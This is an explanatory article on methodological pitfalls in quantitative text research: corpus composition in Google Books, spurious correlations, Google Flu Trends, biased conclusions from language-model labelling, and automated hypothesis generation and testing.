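In English, the median fell for most of the century to a low in 1978, then rose at an increasing rate and ended almost two standard deviations above the levels seen since 1900. In Spanish, it held fairly steady until 1984 and ended more than one standard deviation above its baseline. In German, it peaked around and after both world wars, stayed flat from the 1950s to 2007, then jumped to nearly two standard deviations above its historical mean.

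Bollen and colleagues built a null model from 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases with the same mix of lengths as the English list. Most phrases in Google Books come from recent decades, when publishers produced more books. The null model estimates how much of the rise could come from this bias towards recent language. In all three languages, the distortion phrases rose well above the range that held 95% of the random sets. Resampling the list of phrases 10,000 times barely changed the curves.

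### A change in the books

Three days after the paper appeared, the historian Benjamin Schmidt wrote on Twitter that "everything they find is explained by Google ingesting different books". Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) relays the argument. Google scanned its older books in libraries but got newer ones through agreements with publishers, and the mix changed sharply around 2000. Fiction and reprints of old books both grew enormously, and the reprints are probably why "thou" and "thee" surged around 2016.

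Suppose, for example, that a phrase appears 30 times per 10,000 sentences in fiction and 20 times per 10,000 in other texts. If fiction grows from 10% to 40% of the collection, the overall rate rises from 21 to 24. The phrase becomes 14% more common, although no author writes any differently. The composition of the corpus (the collection of texts) is a confounder here because it changes over time and also affects the count.

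Researchers had known for years that the composition of Google Books shifts. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, pointed out that the corpus, like a library, holds one copy of each book, so an obscure monograph counts as much as a bestseller of the same length. They considered the growing share of scientific and medical texts during the twentieth century a far worse problem. Of the datasets they examined, only the second version of English Fiction was not heavily affected, and they concluded that the vast majority of existing claims based on the corpus were in doubt.

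Bollen and colleagues cited this work in their own defence. They argued that more technical writing should make personal phrases rarer, but they had found these phrases becoming more common. However, the growth of technical writing could have caused the phrases' long decline in English up to 1978, which makes the later rise look so striking. Their data also came from a third version of the corpus, released after Pechenick and colleagues had done their study. Google had published articles about the first two versions but seemed to have left the third "basically undocumented", as Schmidt put it in a tweet that Benzon (2021) reproduced in a blog post.

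Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, made the objection formally. They found that the more a word favours fiction, the more its frequency had risen, and that the frequencies of the separate words in the distortion phrases predict the trend in the phrases. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to Schmidt et al*, answered that nobody can write "completely bad" without writing "completely" and "bad". That is a fair answer for "completely bad", where the words themselves suggest distorted thinking, but a much weaker one for "I am a". If "I", "am" and "a" have all become more common, "I am a" will too, whatever the writers' state of mind. The phrases would show an increase in distorted thinking only if they rose faster than the frequencies of their words predict.

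One of the reply's three further points about fiction is that the null model already controls for changes in the corpus. It does control for a bias towards recent books, but the random phrases have no particular tendency to appear in fiction, whereas the distortion phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English overall. If fiction's share of the corpus grows, the distortion phrases will therefore become more common relative to the random ones even if nobody's thinking has changed. A better null model would use random phrases that are skewed towards fiction to the same degree. There is also a hint of some such difference between the two groups in the original results, where the English distortion phrases were below the level of the random ones from the 1920s to the 1990s, a period that includes the Great Depression and the Second World War.

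Bollen and colleagues also calculated that the growth of fiction would raise the phrases' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the observed rise. However, they had reported the observed rise in standard deviations, which do not show how much more common the phrases became. If a common phrase's frequency has a standard deviation equal to 8% of its average, a 16% increase over that average is two standard deviations, about the size of the whole English surge.

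Their best evidence is that the curve hardly changed when they subtracted the counts in Google's Fiction corpus from the English counts and repeated the analysis. Unless Google's labels miss a lot of fiction, fiction is unlikely to explain the English surge. The timing also counts against Schmidt's explanation, since the English rise began in 1978, long before the mix of books changed around 2000. But the subtraction can't remove changes within nonfiction, such as a shift from legal treatises to memoirs and self-help. The reply also reports no such test for German or Spanish. If Google changed its sources for all three languages at about the same time, their agreement in recent decades is not independent confirmation.

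Even if the way people write has really changed, the change may not be the one Bollen and colleagues suggested. An abstract quoted in Language Log's *Language meets literature* describes a related study of Google Books, which found that words like "feel" and "believe", along with "I" relative to "we", have become more common in recent decades. This reversal of an earlier trend occurred in both fiction and nonfiction. A general turn towards personal writing would raise the count of "I am a" in every kind of book, so the rise would remain with fiction excluded, but it would not mean that more people think like patients with depression. Bollen and colleagues themselves said it was uncertain whether the phrases reflect the wellbeing of society.

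### Keeping the mix constant

The remedy is to compare books of the same kind, but researchers can't do this properly with Google Books because Google has not released a list of the books. Schmidt helped build an alternative, HathiTrust+Bookworm, which lets users filter a large library collection by subject class and place of publication. Researchers can then check whether a trend appears separately in law books, novels and medical texts. A trend that appears only when they are combined comes from a change in the mix of books.

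Some recent studies take partial precautions. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how often people and language models use words of obligation, compares modern stories with Google's fiction corpus and other writing with its general corpus. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) traces stereotypes through a century of Japanese books and magazines, and reports that the mix of genres stayed highly stable. That check is useful, but the collection contains only works whose copyright has expired, which probably excludes far more of what Japan published in the 1990s than in the 1900s. The later texts could therefore be unusual even if the mix of genres is stable.

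Small collections have a simpler version of the same problem. In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), which describes a system for automated research on language, the medieval period and the eighteenth century are each represented by only three or four texts. The study warns that an apparent trend may just reflect the style of individual authors. It also assigned an English translation of Dante to the fourteenth century, although the translator wrote in the nineteenth.

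Adjusting word counts for the amount of text published each year does not correct for the kinds of books the words come from. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) makes this adjustment by dividing the yearly frequency of each of 4,995 words in Google Books by that of "an".

### Why rising series match

Bollen and colleagues noted that the English surge began when American wages stopped keeping pace with productivity, and that it accelerated around the start of the Great Recession and the spread of social media. They presented these links as speculation. Thousands of other things have risen since 1980 and would all seem to fit the surge too.

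In *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level*, Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer (2016) compared the variety of words in Google Books with population size and sea level. In most of the languages they studied, the variety of words during the twentieth century was strongly correlated with the population of a country where people speak the language, and just as strongly with the global sea level. The variety of words in German books even had a correlation of 0.89 with the population of China, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

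Two coins are enough to reproduce the effect. Each year, toss one coin for each series, and add 3 to the series for heads or 1 for tails. Eight years might go as follows:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First series | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Second series | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The coins agree in four years and disagree in four, so the correlation between the yearly increases is zero, but the correlation between the two series themselves is 0.99. Correlation measures whether two series tend to be above their averages at the same time. Any series that keeps rising is below its average early on and above it later, so any two such series will be positively correlated.

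Two unrelated series can correlate strongly even if neither rises steadily. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step up or down. Such a series can stay above its average for decades and then below it for decades. Two unrelated walks over a century may each have only three or four such stretches, and these often happen to line up or to fall opposite each other. A standard significance test treats the hundred yearly values as independent observations, so its p-value is far too small. Lijffijt and colleagues found the same fault in tests that treat every "Matilda" in a novel as an independent observation. The statistician Udny Yule wrote about these "nonsense correlations" in 1926, and the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold analysed them in 1974 as "spurious regressions".

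To see how often unrelated trends correlate, Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer simulated 10,000 random walks with a slight upward drift and compared each with the real sea level. More than half had a correlation above 0.75. They then used differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the year before. The average correlation fell from 0.52 to zero, and the highest was 0.37. Differencing also reduced the correlation between China's population and German vocabulary from 0.89 to a statistically insignificant 0.10.

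Differencing can hide slow effects, because it compares yearly changes instead of levels. If growing prosperity gradually altered how people write over fifty years, the effect might not show up in the yearly changes. Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer therefore repeat a rule of thumb that researchers should model both levels and changes. Differencing also doesn't correct for the composition of a corpus. If Google adds an unusual number of novels in one year, "toes" and "hair" will jump together that year, and their yearly changes will be correlated.

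### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched a service that estimated the current level of flu in the United States from what people typed into its search engine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the percentage of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness, but with a delay of one to two weeks. Search data was available within about a day.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) chose the searches by testing each of the 50 million most common queries separately against the CDC's figures for nine regions. They fitted 450 million models in all, with only 128 weeks of figures per region. They ranked the queries by how well each one predicted weeks left out of its own fit, then added them together from the top down until the combined prediction stopped improving. The resulting 45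 queries all concerned flu, its symptoms and complications, or related illnesses and medicines.

To guard against chance matches, Ginsberg and colleagues had held out 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008. The average correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.97 in those weeks, compared with 0.90 in the weeks used for fitting.

A model that had matched the earlier weeks only by luck would have failed this test. But the test could not distinguish a model that followed flu from one that partly followed winter. The years used to build and test the model had only ordinary seasonal flu, which always came in winter, so a search that people make every winter would have passed as easily as one they make when they have flu. There was a sign of this problem in the ranking, where 19 of the 55 queries just below the chosen 45 had nothing to do with flu. They included some about high school basketball,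 which is a winter sport in America, and "Oscar nominations", which ranked 81st.

In the spring of 2009, a new strain of flu, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual winter season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29 during the first wave, from March to August. The model also underestimated flu throughout the pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the CDC's figures closely, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell short. Searches for complications like these had made up almost half of the model's search volume. The shortfall would be expected if those searches had partly tracked winter illness in general, but the new virus may also have caused different complications, and people with mild symptoms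 may have been quicker to see a doctor.

Google rebuilt the model in September 2009, using data from the first wave. The new version had about 160 queries, 72% of which contained the word "flu". Most of the second wave came after the rebuild, so it tested the model on later data and under unusual conditions. The model's estimates for that wave had a correlation of 0.985 with the CDC's figures.

Two years later, Google Flu Trends began to err in the opposite direction, overestimating flu. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. It overestimated flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the following season it predicted more than double the CDC's figure. Correlation is a poor check for this kind of error, because a model that always doubles the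 true figure correlates perfectly with it.

The usual explanation for the errors was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned of this in 2009, and the rebuilt model may have been more vulnerable to it, since worried people are likely to type the word "flu". Lazer and colleagues doubted that media panic could explain two years of errors, particularly as earlier scares had not caused such errors. They suspected changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses for symptom searches such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This supports their explanation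 but does not prove it, and Google had never published the full list of queries needed for a proper test.

Data from before 2011 could not have revealed a problem caused by changes Google made later, but continued testing against a simple alternative would have revealed it fairly soon. Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a forecast based only on the time of year and the CDC's delayed reports. The simple forecast's average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained information about flu that the delayed reports lacked.

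## Social science findings from text labelled by language models

The Google Books and Google Flu Trends studies counted words and searches. Many questions about text require judgement, such as whether a tweet is hostile or whether a sentence in a party's manifesto leans left or right. Social scientists used to pay students or online workers to make these judgements. Now they often give the texts to a language model with a written instruction, called a prompt, and analyse the labels it returns. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on this practice and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. It then measured how often a model's labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels.

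### How labelling errors create a difference

Suppose researchers want to know which of two parties' politicians write more hostile tweets. In truth, 20% of the tweets are hostile in both parties. The model recognises 90% of the hostile tweets from either party, so its sensitivity is 0.9. But politicians in party B joke more, and the model mistakes 10% of their harmless tweets for hostile ones, compared with 5% for party A. The measured rates are

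party A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%

party B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 26%.

The model has labelled 92% of the tweets correctly and still produced a difference of four percentage points where there was none.

That difference is significant at the 0.05 level if z, the difference divided by its standard error, is above 1.96. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. More tweets reduce the standard error but do not change the four points.

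| Tweets per party | Expected z | Chance of a "significant" difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 84% |
| 8,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% |

With a sound measure, the last column would read 5% in every row.

Labelling errors do less harm when they are equally common in both groups. In this example, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.85, which is the sensitivity (0.9) minus the false-positive rate (0.05). The errors therefore shrink a real difference but don't create a false one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) shows a similar effect in simulated data on students' goals and performance, where random labelling errors make the real relationship harder to detect.

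A less accurate labeller can give an estimate closer to the truth than a more accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0. A labeller that was right 85% of the time, with errors made at random, gave an estimate of 0.62. One that was right 93.6% of the time, but mostly overlooked side effects in patients who had taken the drug, gave 0.37. A third, right 93.8% of the time, mostly overlooked them in the other patients and gave 1.43. Errors that average out to zero across the whole dataset can still bias a comparison between groups. By the algebra in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a model that scores one group half a point too high and an equally large group half a point too low shifts the difference between them by a full point.

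### Thirteen million labels

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks, each with human labels, from 21 published datasets of texts such as tweets, news articles, manifestos and schoolchildren's essays. They had 18 models label the same texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The models ranged from small ones with a billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts) to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

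They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each of which compared how common a label was in two groups of texts. About half of the comparisons used information that came with the dataset, such as the author's gender or party. The program generated the rest by splitting the texts according to length, the presence of a certain word, or chance. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of machine labels, and treated the human result as the truth. They counted four kinds of error:

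- a false positive, where only the machine labels give a significant difference
- a miss, where only the human labels do
- a wrong sign, where both do but in opposite directions
- a wrong size, where both agree on the direction but not on how large the difference is.

The overall risk combines the first three by averaging two error rates, one for hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels and one for hypotheses with a significant difference. The table compares the best model, one of the two worst, and labels assigned at random.

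| Labels from | False positives | Misses | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

This is the basis for the study's headline finding that the best models lead to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses and small models for about half. The small models were hardly better than random labels. The headline percentages give equal weight to each task, and to null and real hypotheses. If every regression counts equally instead, the share of wrong conclusions across all 18 models is only about 18%, judging by the variance in the study's statistics.

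Misses were more common than false positives for every model, as expected if many errors are unrelated to the groups. Larger models had far fewer misses and wrong signs, but false positives fell much less, and in some model families not at all. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than the models did. Unlike random errors, a model's errors can differ systematically between two parties. The sizes of the estimated differences were also unreliable. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant difference in the right direction, its size was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time.

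These are average risks for someone who picks a model and a prompt without looking at the results. The risks are much higher if someone tries every combination and then chooses among the results, and a person who wanted to deceive could do this deliberately. For 94.4% of the null hypotheses, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference. For 98.1% of the real differences, at least one combination hid it, and for about 68% at least one reversed it. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were roughly 90 combinations to choose from, so this is the same analytic flexibility as in the Genesis experiment, with many more options. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered the figure for false positives to 69.7%. Requiring two prompts to agree lowered it further, but only to 59%.

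### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also report that the strongest predictor of error was closeness to the significance threshold. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the machine labels gave a false positive in up to 70% of cases. However, *Language Model Hacking*, a blog post about the study, points out that this has more to do with the threshold than with language models. If p is 0.051, changing a handful of labels for any reason can make the result significant.

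The study's table of predictors also gives a different ranking. Whether there was a significant difference accounts for 56.6% of the explained variance, the particular task for 20.8%, distance from the threshold for 10.2%, and the accuracy of the labels for 7.7%. All the predictors together explain only 15.4% of the variation in errors, so none of them, including label accuracy, is a reliable guide to whether a particular finding is wrong. In one task, labels that scored 93% against the human ones still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

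Prompts account for less than 1% of the explained variance, but this figure may understate their effect. The analysis recorded only whether a prompt was long or short and whether it included examples. It also controlled for accuracy, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt can affect the conclusion by changing accuracy. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst prompts averaged more than ten percentage points. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), models also err in different directions, so researchers who switch models partway through a project may reverse their conclusion without changing their analysis. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four political science tasks and found that the combination of model, prompt and method mattered more than any one of them alone. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore do badly with another.

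### Are the human labels right?

All of these error rates depend on treating the human result as the truth. A hypothesis counts as null if the human labels give a p-value above 0.05, but a test can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the true rates are 20% and 23%, and people have correctly labelled 500 texts from each group. The test will be significant only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the study would classify the hypothesis as null, and if a model's labels revealed the difference, that would be counted as a false positive. Some of the datasets are much smaller, and one has only 150 texts. *Language Model Hacking* also argues, as Kilgarriff did with shopping receipts, that some faint link nearly always exists, so nearly all the "null" hypotheses are probably false.

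Baumann and colleagues tested whether the human and machine estimates differed significantly from each other, which is a fairer test than whether they fell on opposite sides of a threshold. For GPT-4o, the estimates differed significantly in 61% of the cases counted as errors, but in only 45% of the false positives, so more than half of its supposed false positives are compatible with the human estimate. But the estimates also differed significantly in 28% of the cases counted as correct.

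In another check, they estimated the probability that each difference was real and recalculated the error rates a thousand times, each time drawing the "true" answers from those probabilities. The overall risk hardly changed, but GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose by about 12 percentage points while its misses fell. Many differences that were barely significant in the human labels were probably chance findings, so a model that agreed with them was now counted as wrong. The 31% figure is therefore more reliable than its division into false positives and misses.

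Neither check deals with mistakes in the human labels. Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed, but many tasks had only one labeller per text, and a good model may be more careful than an inattentive online worker. But if bad human labels were the main problem, good models should agree with one another. In a separate evaluation of political science data, Yang (2025) found that models agreed poorly with the original labels and only moderately with one another.

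Some of the hypotheses are also artificial. When the program splits texts by whether they contain the word "economy", the word itself may push a model towards a certain label and so make its errors differ between the groups. *Language Model Hacking* suggests relying more on the random splits, where the true association is zero by design. That would be a good test of how easily someone could find a false positive by trying many models, but it would not show how often errors like those in the tweet example arise, because a model can make more mistakes in one random half than in the other only by luck. A more informative null model would use two real groups, such as two parties, and select texts so that careful human labels give both the same rate. Any difference in the machine labels beyond chance would then come from errors.

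Yang and Wang avoided artificial hypotheses by repeating two published studies with eight models in place of the original labellers. In one, a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American pupils, human graders had found that the lessons improved argumentative writing by 0.44 on a standard scale. With each of the eight models as grader, the improvement was still significant but smaller, between 0.19 and 0.35. The other study had reported that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Labels from some models supported this finding, but labels from two supported the opposite. The eight models and the original labellers disagreed with one another on between 29% and 66% of the news items. A clear effect can therefore keep its direction when the labeller changes, but a finding that rests on subtle judgements may not survive.

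### Labelling some texts by hand

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample and ignore the model's labels. With 100 human labels, Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% or more when they mixed human and machine labels without any correction. However, using only human labels misses more real differences. If the true rates in two groups are 20% and 30%, a test on 50 texts from each group will miss the difference about four times in five, compared with about one time in 25 for a test on 500 from each.

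Statistical correction is meant to give a more precise estimate from the same human labels. In the tweet example, suppose people label 100 random tweets from each party. On those tweets, the model's rate should be about two points too high for party A and six points too high for party B. Subtracting these errors from the model's rates for all 2,000 tweets per party gives 20% for both, which removes the false difference. But the errors are estimated from small samples, so the standard error of the difference rises from 1.3 points to about 4. The smaller figure was too low because it ignored the model's errors. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 5.7 points, so the correction should be the better choice.

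Baumann and colleagues tested two ways of using human labels to correct for a model's labelling errors. Design-based supervised learning uses human labels on texts chosen with known probabilities, while confidence-driven inference concentrates human labelling on texts the model is likely to get wrong and adjusts for that choice. Confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced them greatly. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. On average, researchers did better with the human labels alone, and a thousand of those reduced the overall risk of error to about 20%.

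*Language Model Hacking* calls this result surprising, since in theory the corrections should beat a small human sample. One possible reason is that some tasks have dozens of categories. In a survey task with 48 categories, a sample of 100 human labels has only about two per category, which is far too few to estimate a model's errors. The comparison also favours the human sample, because the researchers drew it from the same labels that define the right answer. In some tasks the sample could include up to 70% of those labels. A fresh set of human labels, with different mistakes, would probably do less well. There is good evidence that uncorrected machine labels produce too many false positives, but weaker evidence that researchers should discard machine labels altogether.

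### Fixing the model and prompt in advance

Baumann and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, preregistration, in which researchers publish their choice of model, prompt and analysis before they begin. It is meant to stop researchers from choosing among results, which is easy at present. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers choose models and prompts in widely different ways and report them inconsistently. Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist yet, but anyone can run an existing model first, find a prompt that gives the desired result, and then preregister that prompt.

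*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposed that researchers commit to running their analysis on the first suitable model released after they register, since nobody can have tried it beforehand. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer without human labels. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots became widely available, were written by AI. In the other, models compared two days of a person's food diary and said which had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

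A "hack" was any case in which a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks failed on the next model to be released, as did 32 of the 44 in the diary task, so this check caught about 73% of the hacks in each. When real differences were added to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did on a second try. The wait for a new model averaged two weeks.

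The bar of 53% is very low. With 100 diary pairs, a result needs to reach 59% to be significant, and only two of the 184 valid results did, both from the same model. Most of the hacks were therefore small fluctuations that were unlikely to recur. Overall, 24% of the diary results reached 53%, and after a hack the next model reached it 27% of the time, so a hack on one model barely changed the next model's chance of reaching the bar. In the review task, 12% of all results reached the bar, but 26% did after a hack, which suggests that some models shared the same error. The counts are small, and the five newest models never reached the bar in that task.

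Waiting for a new model protects against researchers who tune a prompt until it gives the answer they want, but not against errors that the new model shares with the old one. If the new model also labels party B's jokes as hostile, a preregistered study of 8,000 tweets per party will find the same false difference with a tiny p-value, and the researchers will discover the mistake only if someone reads a sample of the tweets.

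## Hypotheses about text proposed and tested by machine

In the labelling studies, researchers chose the hypothesis and a language model only labelled the texts. Some newer systems also propose the hypothesis. They search a collection for differences, such as those between Republican and Democratic speeches, and describe them in words. A run can cost about a dollar, so these systems can produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can check by hand. The usual safeguard is a test on held-out data, which removes most chance findings but not those caused by a confounder present throughout the collection.

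### From speeches to a sentence

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called HypotheSAEs. One of its tasks was to find how the two parties differed in 114,000 speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07.

The system first uses a language model to convert each speech into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, so the system trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few active units out of roughly a thousand. Many of these units, called latents, respond to one topic or style, such as talk of illegal immigration. The training does not use the speakers' party affiliations.

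Next, the system fits a regression that predicts the party from the latents. The regression penalises every latent it uses, and the system adjusts the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain. For each of the 20, GPT-4o reads ten speeches that activate the latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then writes a phrase that fits only the first group. GPT-4o writes three such phrases, and the system keeps the one that best matches the latent's behaviour on 200 sample speeches.

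The final test uses only the 20 descriptions. A cheaper model reads 12,000 held-out speeches and records which descriptions fit each one, and a new regression predicts the party from these labels. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. The search considered about a thousand latents, but the Bonferroni correction needs to cover only 20 tests because the search did not use the held-out speeches.

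Movva and colleagues proved that a good description of a predictive latent must also be predictive. Suppose the Republican share is 30 percentage points higher among speeches that activate a latent than among those that don't. Suppose also that the latent is active in 10% of speeches, that its description fits 10%, and that when either is present, the other is too at least 90% of the time. The Republican share must then be at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.9, or about 19 percentage points, higher among speeches that fit the description than among those that don't. The final test depends on the description, so it does not matter here whether latents are real parts of a language model, which researchers dispute. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

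### What survived

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, each of which proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. BERTopic sorts texts into topics, and HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses.

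| Method | News headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs was also tested on data built to have known answers. The outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to one of five topics, and the method identified two of the topics exactly and came close on the other three.

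Some of the 45 hypotheses that passed are not very informative. One is that Republicans are more likely to discuss economic growth, but speeches that discuss it are only one percentage point more likely to be Republican than other speeches. It presumably passed because the regression compares speeches that are alike on the other 19 descriptions. The results about headlines have a better basis because the website Upworthy had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same article, so any difference in clicks is an effect of the headline. But the feature named in the hypothesis, such as surprise, may not be the cause, since nobody varied that feature alone.

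### "I ask unanimous consent"

Of the significant hypotheses about speeches, the presence of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the most strongly linked to Republicans. Speeches with the phrase were Republican 30 percentage points more often than speeches without it. But members use the phrase to speed up routine business, which the majority party usually manages. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2005–07, so one cannot tell from these speeches whether the phrase marks Republicans or whichever party holds the majority. The held-out speeches could confirm the link but had the same limitation, because they came from the same two years.

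Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, exposed the confounder with the system ExperiGen. One language model proposes a hypothesis, and another writes and runs code to test it. The first model then uses the result to revise the hypothesis or look for other explanations. The hypothesis about the phrase passed its first test here too. Later tests showed that the majority party used the phrase about 3.2 times as often as the minority, and that about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the regression included majority status, the coefficient for party fell from 0.30 to 0.02. In a Congress with a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more, and ExperiGen rejected the hypothesis.

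This check required speeches from several Congresses. (Sengupta and colleagues describe their data as covering 2005–07 in one place and six Congresses in another.) Other surviving hypotheses on the HypotheSAEs list may have the same flaw. For example, the list links Democrats with criticism of government policy and of the administration's handling of the Iraq war, which may partly reflect their being out of power.

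Sengupta and colleagues report that ExperiGen found 157 significant hypotheses across ten datasets of texts and images, compared with 76 for HypotheSAEs and 37 for HypoGeniC. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. These shares are rough. For the congressional speeches alone, the paper's figures give 4% for ExperiGen, 17% for HypotheSAEs and 38% for HypoGeniC, with one to three rejections each.

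The paper calls the rejected share a false discovery rate, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a different rate. A significant result is evidence that a link would recur in other texts from the same source, as the link between Republicans and "unanimous consent" would. The reviewers judged whether the link was the one claimed. They were much less able to spot chance associations, which can sound plausible. A system could do well at avoiding chance associations and badly at identifying what the link is, or the reverse.

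A researcher who suspects a confounder can build it into the search. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) modifies HypotheSAEs to do this. In its example, mentions of national parks predict a speaker's party because some states have more public land. One of its methods subtracts each group's average from the latents and the outcome, so that only differences within groups count, and gives small groups as much weight as large ones. In a test where the relevant topics were rare, this method scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering planted differences, compared with 0.23 for the original selection step. It fails when a link reverses between groups, as the "unanimous consent" link does. A second method estimates a separate effect for each group and was the only one to recover such reversals. Both methods require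 someone to name the confounder, and neither could have helped with speeches from a single Congress.

A randomised experiment does not require anyone to identify the confounders. ExperiGen had found that web forms attracted more sign-ups if they were centred and had a soft shadow. A company randomly divided its visitors between its existing page and one with this design, and got 3,400 sign-ups from the first and 15,100 from the second. Many hypotheses about political speech cannot be tested this way, because nobody can randomly assign politicians to parties.

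### Tests that continue until the evidence is strong enough

ExperiGen corrects for the number of rounds it runs on one idea, but not for the number of ideas, so chance findings can still build up before any test on held-out data. Automated systems also tend to keep testing until something works. An analyst who checks the p-value after every test and stops at the first one below 0.05 will get far more than 5% false positives. Multiplying the p-values doesn't fix this. Two tests with p-values of 0.2 give a product of 0.04, but a product that low occurs about 17% of the time when both null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent.

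Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) solved this problem with e-values in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A large payout is evidence against the null hypothesis because the bettor cannot expect to profit if it is true.

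Multiplying e-values corresponds to staking all the winnings on the next bet. If the null hypothesis is true, the next bet will on average multiply the current stake by at most 1, whatever happened before. The expected value of the product therefore also stays at or below 1. Four tests might go as follows:

| Test | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 |
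| 4 | 2 | 24 |

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. The threshold for a 5% error rate is therefore 20, and the quantity exceeds it at the fourth test. The analyst can stop then without raising the error rate, because no rule for when to stop playing makes a fair game profitable on average.

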